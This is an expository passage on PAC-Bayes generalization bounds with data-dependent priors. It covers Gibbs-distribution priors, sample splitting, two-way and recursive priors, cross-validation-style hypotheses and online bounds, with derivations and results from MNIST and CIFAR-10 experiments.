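Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor (2010, 2013) used the same pair of distributions, with Q_β as the posterior and P_β as the prior, and bounded the KL divergence between them by an expression with no unknown quantities. *Tuning the Distribution Dependent Prior in the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, 2016) sets out the argument.

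Put Q = Q_β in the identity above, so that KL(Q‖Q_β) is zero. The ratio Z(L̂)/Z(L) equals the average of e^(β(L−L̂)) under P_β. By Jensen's inequality its logarithm is at least β[L(P_β) − L̂(P_β)]. This holds on each single sample, with no averaging, and gives

KL(Q_β‖P_β) ≤ β[L(Q_β) − L̂(Q_β)] − β[L(P_β) − L̂(P_β)].

So the KL is at most β times the difference between two generalization gaps, and PAC-Bayes itself limits both. Apply the kl bound with P_β as the prior, and then Pinsker's inequality. Write K for KL(Q_β‖P_β) and ℓ for ln(2√n/δ). The gap of Q_β is at most √((K+ℓ)/2n). The gap of P_β is at most √(ℓ/2n) in either direction, because the divergence of P_β from itself is zero. The kl bound covers all posteriors at once, so both limits hold on the same samples, and

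K ≤ β√((K+ℓ)/2n) + β√(ℓ/2n).

K is now on both sides. Since K = (√(K+ℓ) − √ℓ)(√(K+ℓ) + √ℓ), dividing by the last factor gives √(K+ℓ) ≤ √ℓ + β/√(2n). Squaring and subtracting ℓ yields

KL(Q_β‖P_β) ≤ β²/(2n) + β√(2 ln(2√n/δ)/n).

Inserting this in the kl bound gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

kl(L̂(Q_β)‖L(Q_β)) ≤ [β²/(2n) + β√(2 ln(2√n/δ)/n) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

Published restatements of the theorem differ. Oneto and colleagues put the logarithm under the square root but have β²/n in place of β²/(2n). Dziugaite and Roy have β²/(2n) but put the logarithm outside the root. The derivation above supports β²/(2n) with the logarithm inside. With β = n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the middle term is 407 if the logarithm is inside the root and 1,173 if it is outside.

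By Pinsker's inequality, the bound also implies that the gap L(Q_β) − L̂(Q_β) is at most β/(2n) + √(ℓ/2n). The same β/(2n) term appears in the averaged version of Catoni's argument.

Oneto and colleagues tightened the result by leaving β|L(Q_β) − L̂(Q_β)| on the right-hand side instead of bounding the gap with Pinsker's inequality. They then solved for the risk numerically. The table compares the bounds for n = 10,000, 95% confidence and a training error held at 5%.

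| β | Limit on KL(Q_β‖P_β) | Limit on risk, Lever and co-authors | Limit on risk, without Pinsker | Limit on risk, localized bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 90.7 | 8.7% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 5,407 | 53% | 46% | does not apply |

The guarantee is excellent at β = 100, but the calculation holds the training error at 5% and so ignores how difficult that error is to reach. Catoni defines the empirical dimension of a model as the smallest d for which the training error of Q_β exceeds the lowest attainable value by at most d/β, at every β. Guaranteeing an excess of at most one percentage point therefore requires β = 100d. For a model of dimension 10, this is 1,000, and the table shows that the bound is still acceptable there. For dimension 1,000, it is 100,000, ten times the sample size, and the bound on the risk is practically 100%.

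The inverse temperature β also has to be fixed in advance, since it is part of the prior. Oneto and colleagues let the learner choose β from a list fixed beforehand, with a small correction to δ. On an artificial problem with up to 200 points on two circles and linear separators as hypotheses, the resulting bounds were only slightly looser than if the best β had been known from the start.

Other work has adapted the argument. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) proves a similar bound for a single hypothesis drawn from Q_β and uses it as a baseline in experiments. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) extends the argument to learners that choose actions and observe only the rewards of those actions. The data can be dependent in this setting, but the argument still holds because any PAC-Bayes bound with the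 Gibbs prior can limit the two gaps. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) makes the prior computable by replacing D with a known distribution. The learner then has to guess a distribution close to D, so part of the original problem remains.

### What the bound loses

The upper bound on the KL term depends only on β, n and δ. The prior P_β was meant to bring in knowledge of D, but the last steps of the proof replace everything specific to D with a worst case. The data therefore affect the final bound only through the training error and the β the learner needed to reach it.

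Let the labels be coin flips, and let the hypotheses again be all labelings of a long list of inputs, with a uniform base distribution. Under Q_β, each wrong training label multiplies a labeling's weight by e^(−β/n), so the training error is close to 1/(1+e^(β/n)). With n = 10,000 and β = 100,000, this is about 0.005%, while the risk is 50%. Any valid bound that uses only β, n, δ and the training error must then be at least 50% for these values. A network trained on real digits with the same β and training error would get the same useless bound, even if it made hardly any mistakes on new digits.

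Dziugaite and Roy make this objection in general terms and report that real data behave differently from randomized labels at large β. They conclude that the bound on the KL "gives up too much". A bound for β above n has to use more information about the problem. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) develops a method for the entire range of β.

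### From the distribution to the sample

Estimating the prior from S can recover that information. Replacing the unknown L in P_β with L̂ turns the prior into Q_β, so the KL becomes zero. But the prior then depends on the sample, and the log-moment is no longer at most ln(2√n).

When the labels are coin flips and β = n = 10,000, every labeling has a risk of 1/2, so P_β is uniform and KL(Q_β‖P_β) is about 1,110. Using Q_β as the prior reduces the KL term to zero. However, a labeling drawn from Q_β gets each training label right with probability 0.731, so it matches all n with probability 0.731^n, and e^F is then 2^n. This event alone contributes 1.462^n to the average, which puts the log-moment at about 3,799. The increase in the log-moment is more than three times the reduction in the KL term. To keep the log-moment at its old value, the learner can estimate the prior from some of the examples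 and leave those examples out of the empirical risk.

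## Sample splitting and lists of candidate priors

The learner can use data to choose the prior in two ways that require almost no change to the standard proof. It can fix several priors in advance and pick one after seeing the sample, or it can train the prior on some of the examples and compute the bound on the rest.

### Picking from a list

Suppose the learner fixes K priors, P₁ to P_K, before seeing S. The kl bound applies to each of them with δ/K in place of δ. By the union bound, the argument that produced ln M for a finite list of hypotheses, it follows that with probability at least 1−δ, every posterior Q and every k satisfy

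kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P_k) + ln K + ln(2√n/δ)] / n,

and the learner can use whichever k gives the smallest right-hand side.

Bounding the log-moment directly gives the same result. Whichever prior the learner uses, the average of e^F under it is at most the sum of the averages under all K priors. Each of those averages has expectation at most 2√n over samples, so the log-moment is at most ln K + ln(2√n). A list of a thousand priors therefore adds 6.9 to the numerator. In the MNIST-sized example with a KL of 5,000, this raises the bound on the risk by about 0.01 percentage points.

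Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, chose the width of their prior this way, following an earlier paper by John Langford and Rich Caruana. The prior was a Gaussian centered at the random initial weights w₀, with the same variance λ for every weight. No single λ was a good choice in advance, so they allowed λ = 0.1·e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, which makes neighboring variances differ by about 1%. Because the list is infinite, the priors could not have equal shares of δ, so the jth prior got 6δ/(π²j²). These shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Picking the jth prior then adds ln(π²j²/6) to the numerator in place of ln K. During training, they treated λ as continuous and let gradient descent adjust it along with the weights. Afterwards, they rounded it to whichever neighboring grid value gave the better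 bound.

Their optimization started at λ = e^(−6), a standard deviation of about 0.05. This corresponds to j ≈ 370 and adds 12.3 to the numerator. Even j = 10,000, which gives a prior far too narrow to be useful, would add only 19. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, trained on 55,000 images, the KL was 5,144 and the bound was 16.1%, so tuning the width after seeing the data barely loosened the bound.

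Lists work well for choosing a few numerical settings, but finding a good center for the prior requires training on some data. Take the hypothetical network from the previous section, with a million weights, σ = 0.01 and a distance of 10 between initial and trained weights. A list of centers that comes within distance 5 of every point in the ball of radius 10 around the initial weights needs at least 2^1,000,000 entries, because a ball of radius 5 has only 2^(−1,000,000) of the volume. ln K is then at least 693,000, while halving the distance lowers the KL by only 375,000, from 500,000 to 125,000. A finer grid makes the total even larger.

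### Training the prior on part of the sample

Let S₁ be the first m examples and S₂ the remaining n−m. The learner fixes m and a rule that turns S₁ into a prior P_S₁, for instance by training a network on S₁ and centering a Gaussian on its weights. The bound then uses the empirical risk on S₂ alone, written L̂₂.

To see why this is valid, imagine that somebody reveals S₁ first. The prior is now a fixed distribution. Because the examples are independent, S₂ still consists of n−m independent draws from D, whatever S₁ turned out to be. The original theorem therefore applies to S₂ with this prior, and it fails with probability at most δ. That is true for every possible S₁, so it remains true on average over S₁. *MAGDrop* (2025), a recent method for training networks with dropout, rests its guarantee on this argument. In terms of the log-moment, the averages over hypotheses and over S₂ can still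 trade places once S₁ is given:

E_S₁ E_S₂ E_(h∼P_S₁) e^F(h,S₂) = E_S₁ E_(h∼P_S₁) E_S₂ e^F(h,S₂) ≤ 2√(n−m).

The resulting bound, which *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* writes out in this form, is

kl(L̂₂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P_S₁) + ln(2√(n−m)/δ)] / (n−m).

The posterior Q may still depend on all n examples, because the theorem covers every Q simultaneously. The learner can choose Q by looking at S₁, S₂ or both, and only the empirical risk has to leave out S₁. Dziugaite and colleagues stress this freedom in choosing Q because it separates the method from an ordinary held-out test, where the test examples play no part in training.

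Memorizing half of the coin-flip labels should not improve the bound, and with sample splitting it does not. With n = 1,000 and m = 500, a prior spread over the labelings that agree with S₁ has a KL of 346.6, half the original value. Earlier, a larger log-moment offset this saving. Now the log-moment stays small, but the divisor also falls by half. The right-hand side is (346.6 + 6.8)/500 ≈ 0.707, so the bound on the risk is 50.7%, compared with 50.4% for the prior that saw no labels.

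In useful problems, the KL can fall much faster than the divisor. The MNIST-sized example had n = 60,000, an empirical risk of 2%, a KL of 5,000 and a limit of 13.4% on the risk. Suppose the learner uses half of the sample for the prior and the empirical risk stays at 2%. The new bound is better than the original if the KL falls below about 2,500. If the KL falls to 500, the limit on the risk is 5.7%. If the learner uses 90% of the sample for the prior, only 6,000 examples remain, and the KL has to fall below about 490 for the new bound to be better.

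The learner can also combine the two methods by training K priors on S₁ and using S₂ to pick one, which again adds ln K to the numerator.

### When a split beats the oracle prior

Dziugaite and colleagues showed that a prior trained on part of the sample can beat the oracle prior P*. Splitting can therefore help even a learner who knows D, so S₁ does more than provide an estimate of P*.

They worked with a bound that is linear in the KL. For a constant γ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, it says that with probability at least 1−δ every Q satisfies

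L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q)/γ + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / (2γ(1−γ)n).

As before, let W be a hypothesis drawn from the posterior Q(S). Given S₁, the prior that minimizes the expected KL is E[Q(S) | S₁], the average of Q(S) over the possible values of the other n−m examples. This is called the data-dependent oracle prior. The argument that gave an expected KL of I(W;S) for P* also works with S₁ held fixed, and the expected KL becomes the conditional mutual information I(W;S | S₁). This measures how much somebody who already knows S₁ would learn about the rest of the sample from W.

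Proposition 3.1 of their paper compares the expected values of the two bounds. Splitting gives the tighter one when

I(W;S)/n − I(W;S | S₁)/(n−m) > 2(1−γ)·E[L̂₂(Q) − L̂(Q)] + (m/(n−m))·ln(1/δ)/n.

The left-hand side, called the information rate gain, is the reduction in KL per example used to evaluate the bound. The first term on the right is an excess bias. It is positive if the learner fits S₁ better than S₂, because the bound leaves out the examples with the lowest errors. The last term is the increase from dividing ln(1/δ) by a smaller number of examples, which is small unless m is close to n.

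The condition becomes more transparent with the chain rule for mutual information, I(W;S) = I(W;S₁) + I(W;S | S₁). If the excess bias is zero, it reduces to

I(W;S₁) > (m/n)·[I(W;S) + ln(1/δ)].

So splitting is worthwhile only if the examples in S₁ account for more than their proportional share of the information the learner takes from the sample. It is worthwhile, for example, if the first 10% of the examples account for half of that information.

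For a learner that ignores the order of its examples, splitting never improves on the true oracle prior. Because the examples are independent, the information that W shares with one of them cannot decrease when others are already known. Later examples therefore account for at least as much information as earlier ones, and the first m account for at most m/n of the total. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, does depend on order. It processes examples in small batches, and the early batches can influence the final weights more than the late ones.

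Dziugaite and colleagues built a small example around this, with 100 training points, each labeled +1 or −1. A few input coordinates carry the label exactly, and many others contain Gaussian noise. The learner is a linear classifier that passes through the data once. At step t, it multiplies the tth input by its label and by a step size of 1/t, then adds the result to its weights. After the pass, it adds Gaussian noise to the weights on the noisy coordinates. The first point therefore counts 100 times as much as the last, and its noise ends up in the weights. The first 24 points account for 98% of the sum of the squared step sizes, which determines how much input noise accumulates.

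With the best prior that doesn't depend on the data, the expected value of the linear bound is at least about 1.1, so it is provably vacuous. Knowing D exactly doesn't help, because the noise in the early points differs from one sample to the next. If the prior may depend on the first 24 points, the bound is about 0.15. Both figures use the best γ for their prior. The example is artificial, with step sizes chosen to produce the effect, but it shows that a data-dependent prior can give a non-vacuous linear bound when no data-independent prior does.

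The oracle prior P* is unavailable in practice, and without splitting, the prior is usually centered on random initial weights. For a network, the distance between such a prior and P* can add a very large term to the expected KL, and even a modest S₁ can remove most of that term. This further advantage of splitting doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

### From support vector machines to deep networks

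The method predates its use in deep learning. In *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2006) learned a prior for support vector machines from part of the training sample and obtained tighter bounds than with the original PAC-Bayes theorem. They also used the bound to set the classifier's parameters, which gave accuracy that compared favorably with cross-validation and took much less computation. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors*, Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues (2012) developed new training algorithms whose objective includes a term that favors a smaller bound. In their experiments, combining a learned prior with one of these algorithms, the prior SVM, gave the tightest bounds.

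For neural networks, Dziugaite and colleagues centered the posterior on the weights that ordinary stochastic gradient descent learned from the full data set. They centered the prior on the weights that the same procedure learned from only the first fraction α of the data. Both runs used the same initial weights and order of examples, so they are identical until that fraction is used up. For Gaussians of a fixed width, the KL term in the bound depends on the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by the number of examples left to evaluate the bound.

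They also estimated how much a learner would gain from knowing D. They added fresh examples, which they called a ghost sample, to bring the prior's training data up to full size. At small α this moved the prior closer to the posterior, but by α = 0.4 the prior trained on S₁ alone was just as close on all three combinations of network and data they tested. The α that minimized the distance varied with the network, from below 0.1 for a small convolutional network to more than 0.2 for a fully connected one.

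On MNIST, the paper's best bound for a network trained in the ordinary way was about 11%. The best previously published bound was 46%, from a method that compresses the trained network. The bound became looser with longer training, which suggests that late training moves the weights in ways that can't be predicted from the first part of the data.

Training the posterior to minimize the bound itself gave much tighter bounds. For a fully connected network on MNIST, a prior centered on random weights gave a bound of 30.3% and a test error of 11.6%, while a prior trained on 70% of the data gave a bound of 3.1% and a test error of 2.2%. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the best bound was about 23%, for a predictor with an error of about 20%. Standard training of the same network reached an error of about 16%, so obtaining the guarantee raised the error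 by about four points.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues ran a larger study of this kind in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020). They call the numerical value of the bound a risk certificate. Their prior was a Gaussian centred on a network trained on half of the data, or on 70% for some of the CIFAR-10 runs. They used dropout at this stage because the prior overfitted easily. They then started the posterior at the prior and trained it on all n examples with an objective derived from a PAC-Bayes bound. The table gives their results for one of these objectives.

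| Data and network | Prior | Certificate | Test error of the posterior | Test error of the prior's center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random weights | 31.6% | 9.2% | 87.9% |
| MNIST, fully connected | trained on 50% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | random weights | 21.7% | 5.1% | 94.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | trained on 50% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | trained on 70% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 14.9% |

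Training the prior improved the certificate on the fully connected network by a factor of eleven. It also improved the predictor, because with a prior centered at random weights, the KL penalty kept the posterior from moving far enough to fit the data well.

The 31.6% figure for random weights also helps settle an older disagreement. A 2019 preprint by Rivasplata and two co-authors had reported a bound of 2.3% for the same architecture without using data for the prior. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce that bound, even after corresponding with Rivasplata and the co-authors, and their own figure of 30.3% is close to the later 31.6%.

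Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues searched over many settings, so they needed a union bound over those that shaped the prior. These were the prior's width, its dropout rate, and the learning rate and momentum used to train it, and the values they list make 210 combinations. Settings that affect only the posterior need no union bound, since the theorem covers every Q. The union bound adds 5.3 to a numerator that they divide by 30,000 on MNIST. They point out that even 42 million combinations would make no real difference, since the right-hand side would grow by less than 0.0006.

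A follow-up, *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021), found similarly tight certificates on six classification data sets and concluded that learning the prior was crucial to obtaining them.

### A posterior that stays at the prior

Three of the table's five rows use a prior that came from data, and in those rows the last two columns are nearly the same. Almost all of the learning had happened by the time the prior was complete, so the posterior differs little from the prior.

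Consider the limiting case, in which Q = P_S₁ exactly. The KL term is zero, and the split-sample bound becomes

kl(L̂₂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ ln(2√(n−m)/δ) / (n−m).

Here Q depends on S₁ alone, so S₂ is an ordinary test set and no PAC-Bayes theorem is necessary. A standard Chernoff bound, which Dziugaite and Roy use for their own test errors, gives the same inequality with ln(2/δ) in the numerator. The PAC-Bayes bound has an extra ln √(n−m) because it covers every posterior, and this term remains even when the posterior equals the prior. With 30,000 examples in S₂, an empirical risk of 2% and δ = 0.05, the PAC-Bayes bound is 2.4% and the test-set bound is 2.2%.

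The PAC-Bayes machinery therefore helps only if moving Q away from P_S₁ lowers the error by more than the KL term adds. This rarely happened in the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with a nine-layer network and half of the data used to learn the prior, the prior's center had a test error of 25.2%. One objective let the posterior move and lowered the test error to 23.1%, but the certificate was 37.3%. Another kept the posterior close to the prior and gave a certificate of 29.0%, with a test error of 25.4%. On MNIST, when they weakened the KL penalty for the convolutional network, the test error fell from 1.04% to 1.01%, but the certificate rose from 1.6% to 3.0%.

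A plain test on held-out data would also have given a tighter bound in the last row of the table. The center of that prior is a deterministic network, trained on 35,000 images, with a test error of 14.9%. If its error rate is the same on the 15,000 images not used to train it, the Chernoff bound at the same confidence limits its risk to about 15.8%. The reported certificate is 18.1% and covers only a randomized predictor.

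García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) conclude in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* that on tasks like CIFAR-10 a data-dependent prior amounts to a train-test split with added complexity. They cite the results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, where they see posteriors with negligible divergence from their priors and no gain in performance. Their conclusion is a little too strong, since the nine-layer network did improve by two points, but it fairly describes the runs with tight certificates. The criticism deserves some weight because Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor were among those who introduced the method in 2006.

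Their own work returns to data-free priors, and its results show how much splitting the data contributes. On the fully connected MNIST network, their best certificate is 31.5%, almost the same as the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported for random weights five years earlier. On CIFAR-10, their best is about 74%, for a network with four layers and fewer than 10,000 weights. This bound is not vacuous, because random guessing has an error of 90%, but it is more than four times the best split-data certificate. Networks with nine or more layers gave vacuous bounds. In the preprint, they describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks. That can only be true of data-free priors, since the split-data bounds of 2020 were also non-vacuous.

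García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor (2026) published a version of this work in *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks*, with tighter explicit forms of the kl bound and a method for minimizing bounds on the error rate directly. These improve the inequality and the optimization, but the method still needs a prior, and *MAGDrop* continues to train it on a separate part of the data. Its second stage trains the posterior on S₂ alone, although the theorem would allow it to reuse S₁.

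Dziugaite and colleagues concede that anyone who only wants the tightest guarantee should train on most of the data and hold out a small part for a test. They prefer the split-sample bound because it applies to a posterior trained on all n examples, and because they want to understand why training generalizes, which a test score does not explain. But excluding S₁ from the empirical risk is still a drawback for a learner who wants both a good predictor and a good guarantee. The drawback is largest when data are scarce, since a prior good enough to keep the KL small may then need most of the sample. One remedy is to train a prior on each part of the data and evaluate it on the other, as *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) does for majority votes.

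## Splitting the sample and still counting every example

Plain splitting leaves the examples used to train the prior out of the bound's divisor, and more examples are left out when a learner updates the prior repeatedly. Suppose 60,000 examples arrive in ten equal batches, and the posterior from each batch becomes the prior for the next. The final bound divides by 6,000, the size of the last batch, no matter how informative the earlier batches were. Several methods partly fix this while still testing each prior only on examples that were not used to train it.

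### Each half supplies a prior for the other half

Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, train one prior P_S₁ on the first m examples, S₁, and another prior P_S₂ on the remaining n−m, S₂. The posterior Q can use all n. They apply the split-sample bound twice, with δ/2 each time, pairing P_S₁ with the empirical risk on S₂ and P_S₂ with the empirical risk on S₁. The usual bounds on both log-moments hold because each prior is independent of the examples used to test it.

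The empirical risk on the whole sample is an average of the two partial ones, with weights m/n and (n−m)/n. Since kl is convex, averaging the two bounds with the same weights gives

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P_S₁) + KL(Q‖P_S₂) + ln(16√(m(n−m))/δ²)] / n.

The last term in the published lemma is ln(4√(m(n−m))/δ), but the two logarithms in its proof add up to the larger expression used here. The difference is 4.4 at δ = 0.05.

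The divisor is n again, but the bound now has two KL terms. With n = 60,000, an even split and a value of 500 for each KL term, the right-hand side is 1,019/60,000 ≈ 0.017. The plain split gives about the same margin, 509/30,000 ≈ 0.017. The gain is that the training errors on S₁ count again, which helps if the learner fits S₁ better than S₂. An uneven split usually does worse, because the prior trained on the smaller part tends to be far from Q. For the learner that memorizes 1,000 coin-flip labels, the two KL terms are 346.6 each, and their sum is 693.1, the same as the single KL term with a uniform prior.

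In practical problems the two terms together can be much smaller than the KL from a fixed prior. Mhammedi and colleagues compared the two kinds of prior in the kl bound, using logistic regression on eight standard data sets. The two-way split gave the tighter bound on all but the two smallest. On a data set of 6,500 mushrooms the bound fell from 5.5% to 1.6%, and on a census data set with 24,130 examples it fell from 23.4% to 19.8%. On one of the two smallest, with 244 examples, it rose from 41.1% to 45.9%, presumably because 122 examples are too few to train a good prior.

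The paper's main result is a different bound that uses the same two priors. Its leading term depends on how differently Q performs from a predictor trained on half of the data, on the same examples, rather than on how many errors Q makes. In the experiments, the kl bound with two-way priors was tighter on seven of the eight data sets, but bounding a difference in losses led to a method for updating priors many times.

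### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Let h* be a reference hypothesis trained on S₁. The risk L(Q) is the sum of L(h*) and the excess risk L(Q) − L(h*). The excess risk is easier to estimate than L(Q) if Q and h* make mostly the same mistakes, and the bound on L(h*) needs no KL term. However, a plain split still estimates both terms from S₂ alone.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, replace h* with the prior itself and scale its risk by a factor γ, usually below 1:

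L(Q) = [L(Q) − γL(P)] + γL(P).

L(P) is the risk of a randomized predictor, just as L(Q) is, so the learner can break it up in the same way. With three batches S₁, S₂ and S₃, a fixed prior P₀ and intermediate distributions P₁ and P₂, this gives

L(Q) = [L(Q) − γ₃L(P₂)] + γ₃[L(P₂) − γ₂L(P₁)] + γ₃γ₂L(P₁).

A separate PAC-Bayes bound, with a third of δ, covers each of the three parts:

| Quantity to bound | Prior | Data used for training | Data used in the bound |
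|---|---|---|---|
| L(P₁) | P₀ | S₁ | S₁, S₂, S₃ |
| L(P₂) − γ₂L(P₁) | P₁ | S₁, S₂ | S₂, S₃ |
| L(Q) − γ₃L(P₂) | P₂ | S₁, S₂, S₃ | S₃ |

P₁ is a posterior in the first row, so its empirical risk can include S₁, but it is the prior in the second row, where the bound must exclude S₁. In every row, the prior is fixed before the learner sees any of the data in the last column, so the order of averaging over samples and hypotheses can be swapped as usual. Similarly, γ₂ may depend only on S₁, and γ₃ only on S₁ and S₂, because a scaling factor tuned on the evaluation data would bias the estimate of the excess. The learner can also fix a list of factors in advance and pick the best one, which requires a union bound over the list.

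The ordinary kl bound loses most of the advantage of working with an excess. Suppose γ = 1/2. The excess loss on a single example is then 0 if both predictors are right, 1/2 if both are wrong, 1 if only the new one is wrong and −1/2 if only the old one is wrong. If both are wrong on 8% of examples, only the new one on 2% and only the old one on 2%, the average excess is 5%. The variance is small because 88% of the values are 0. But to use kl, the learner would have to rescale the range from [−1/2, 1] to [0, 1]. The average would become 0.37, and kl allows for much larger fluctuations around that value. With a right-hand side of B = 0.001, the limit on the excess is 8.3%.

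Wu and colleagues instead ask whether the excess is at least 0, at least 1/2 and at least 1. The excess equals −1/2 plus half the number of yes answers. In the example, the answers are yes 98%, 10% and 2% of the time, and the kl bound is tight for frequencies near 0 or 1. Bounding each frequency separately with the same B gives a limit of 6.3%.

The paper's two-stage run on MNIST shows how the parts combine. The learner trains P₁ on 30,000 images and bounds its risk using all 60,000. The KL is about 1,440, and the bound is 37.0%. It then trains Q with P₁ as the prior and γ = 1/2. On the other 30,000 images the average excess is 1.3%, the KL is about 720, and the limit on the excess is 13.6%. The bound on the risk of Q is therefore

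0.136 + ½ × 0.370 = 0.321.

Runs with more stages used smaller early batches. With eight stages, the first batch had 469 images, later ones roughly doubled in size, and the last had 30,000. P₁ had an error of 53% and a bound of 61%, but its weight in the final sum was only 1/128, so it contributed less than half a percentage point. The table compares these runs with other priors Wu and colleagues tested, on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images of the same size.

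| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion test error | Fashion bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Same, with excess over h* | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

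More stages helped on both data sets, but on MNIST the gains were shrinking. Each stage's bound is half the previous bound plus a limit on the excess, and that limit had settled at about 7.4%. If it stays there, further stages cannot bring the bound below 14.8%.

The comparison overstates the method's advantage because the competing priors were poor. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reached a bound of 2.8% on MNIST with a prior trained on half of the data, compared with 40.8% in this table. Wu and colleagues trained their priors by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound, and the KL penalty kept those priors close to the random initial weights. Their reference network h*, trained on half of the images without this penalty, had an error of 2.6% on the other half and a test-set bound of 2.9%. The experiments show that recursion can improve a weak prior step by step, but not that it beats a prior trained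 in the ordinary way.

A held-out test also gives tighter risk bounds than the recursion in these runs. In the eight-stage run, the seventh distribution never used the last 30,000 images, and its test error was 9.9%. If its error on those images was the same, a Chernoff bound limits its risk to about 10.4%. The eighth stage lowered the test error by 0.2 points, and the bound for the resulting posterior was 15.8%. Even in the two-stage run, testing P₁ on the second half of the data would limit its risk to about 26% instead of 37.0%, which would lower the final bound from 32% to 27%. Using the whole sample to bound an early prior makes most sense when few examples arrive after it and its KL is small. Wu and colleagues leave data that actually arrive in sequence to future work. Seldin, one of the paper's co-authors, has since included a section on the method in a textbook, *Machine Learning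 The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2026).

### Hypotheses that leave out different examples

Another way to reuse the data comes from cross-validation. In *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016) train M hypotheses, each on its own subset of r examples, and measure each one's error on the n−r examples it did not use. In k-fold cross-validation, for instance, M is k and each hypothesis leaves out a different one of k equal parts of the sample. The learner chooses the subsets by position in the sample, without looking at the examples.

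The hypotheses depend on the data, but the prior does not, because it is a distribution over places in a list, usually with weight 1/M for each. Whichever hypothesis ends up in a given place, its n−r validation examples are independent of it. With F equal to n−r times the kl between its validation error and its risk, the average of e^F over samples is at most 2√(n−r). The log-moment only averages these M quantities over the prior, so the validation sets can overlap as much as they like. With L̂_val(Q) for the average validation error under Q, the bound is

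kl(L̂_val(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√(n−r)/δ)] / (n−r).

With a uniform prior over M hypotheses, the KL is at most ln M. Five-fold cross-validation on 2,000 examples holds out only 400 for each hypothesis, so the divisor is 400. Thiemann and colleagues get the most from doing the reverse, training many hypotheses on tiny sets. In one experiment with 2,000 examples, they trained each hypothesis on 41 and held out the rest, which left a divisor of 1,959. Even with M = 2,000, the KL can't exceed 7.6, and B is at most 0.008.

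Q can only reweight hypotheses that were each trained on r examples. This worked for support vector machines on the paper's eight small data sets, where a weighted vote was about as accurate as one machine trained on all the data and tuned by cross-validation. The vote also took much less time to train, because the training time of a support vector machine grows faster than the square of the sample size. A neural network trained on 41 images would be far less useful, and increasing r would make the divisor small again.

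### A new prior for every example

Splitting can go as far as one example at a time. *Online PAC-Bayes Learning* (Haddouche and Guedj, 2022) gives bounds for data that arrive as a stream, where the prior for each example can use all the earlier ones. It also covers dependent data, but the central argument is short when the examples are independent.

Let P_i be a prior computed from the first i−1 examples, and let ℓ(h,z_i) be the loss of h on the ith example. Once the first i−1 examples are known, P_i is fixed and z_i is still a fresh draw. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the average of exp(λ(L(h) − ℓ(h,z_i))) to e^(λ²/8), for h drawn from P_i. Multiplying the n factors together, and averaging over the last example first, gives at most e^(nλ²/8). One use of Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, all sequences Q₁, …, Q_n satisfy

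average L(Q_i) ≤ average ℓ(Q_i,z_i) + [Σ KL(Q_i‖P_i) + ln(1/δ)]/(λn) + λ/8,

where the averages run over the n rounds.

If the learner sets Q_i = P_i, every KL term is zero. The learner uses each example first to test the current predictor and then to train the next one. With n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and the best λ, the margin is half a percentage point. But the guarantee applies to a predictor that picks one of the n rounds at random, including early rounds that follow hardly any training.

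A learner who wants a guarantee for one final Q has to use it in every round, which adds KL(Q‖P_i) to the sum each time. Dividing the sum by n leaves the average KL, which no longer shrinks as the sample grows. An average of 2 makes the bound vacuous for every λ, because 2/λ + λ/8 is never less than 1. Wu and colleagues raise a similar objection to a 2023 paper by Haddouche and Guedj, whose guarantee is also for an aggregate of many posteriors, and add that maintaining them all takes a lot of computing resources.

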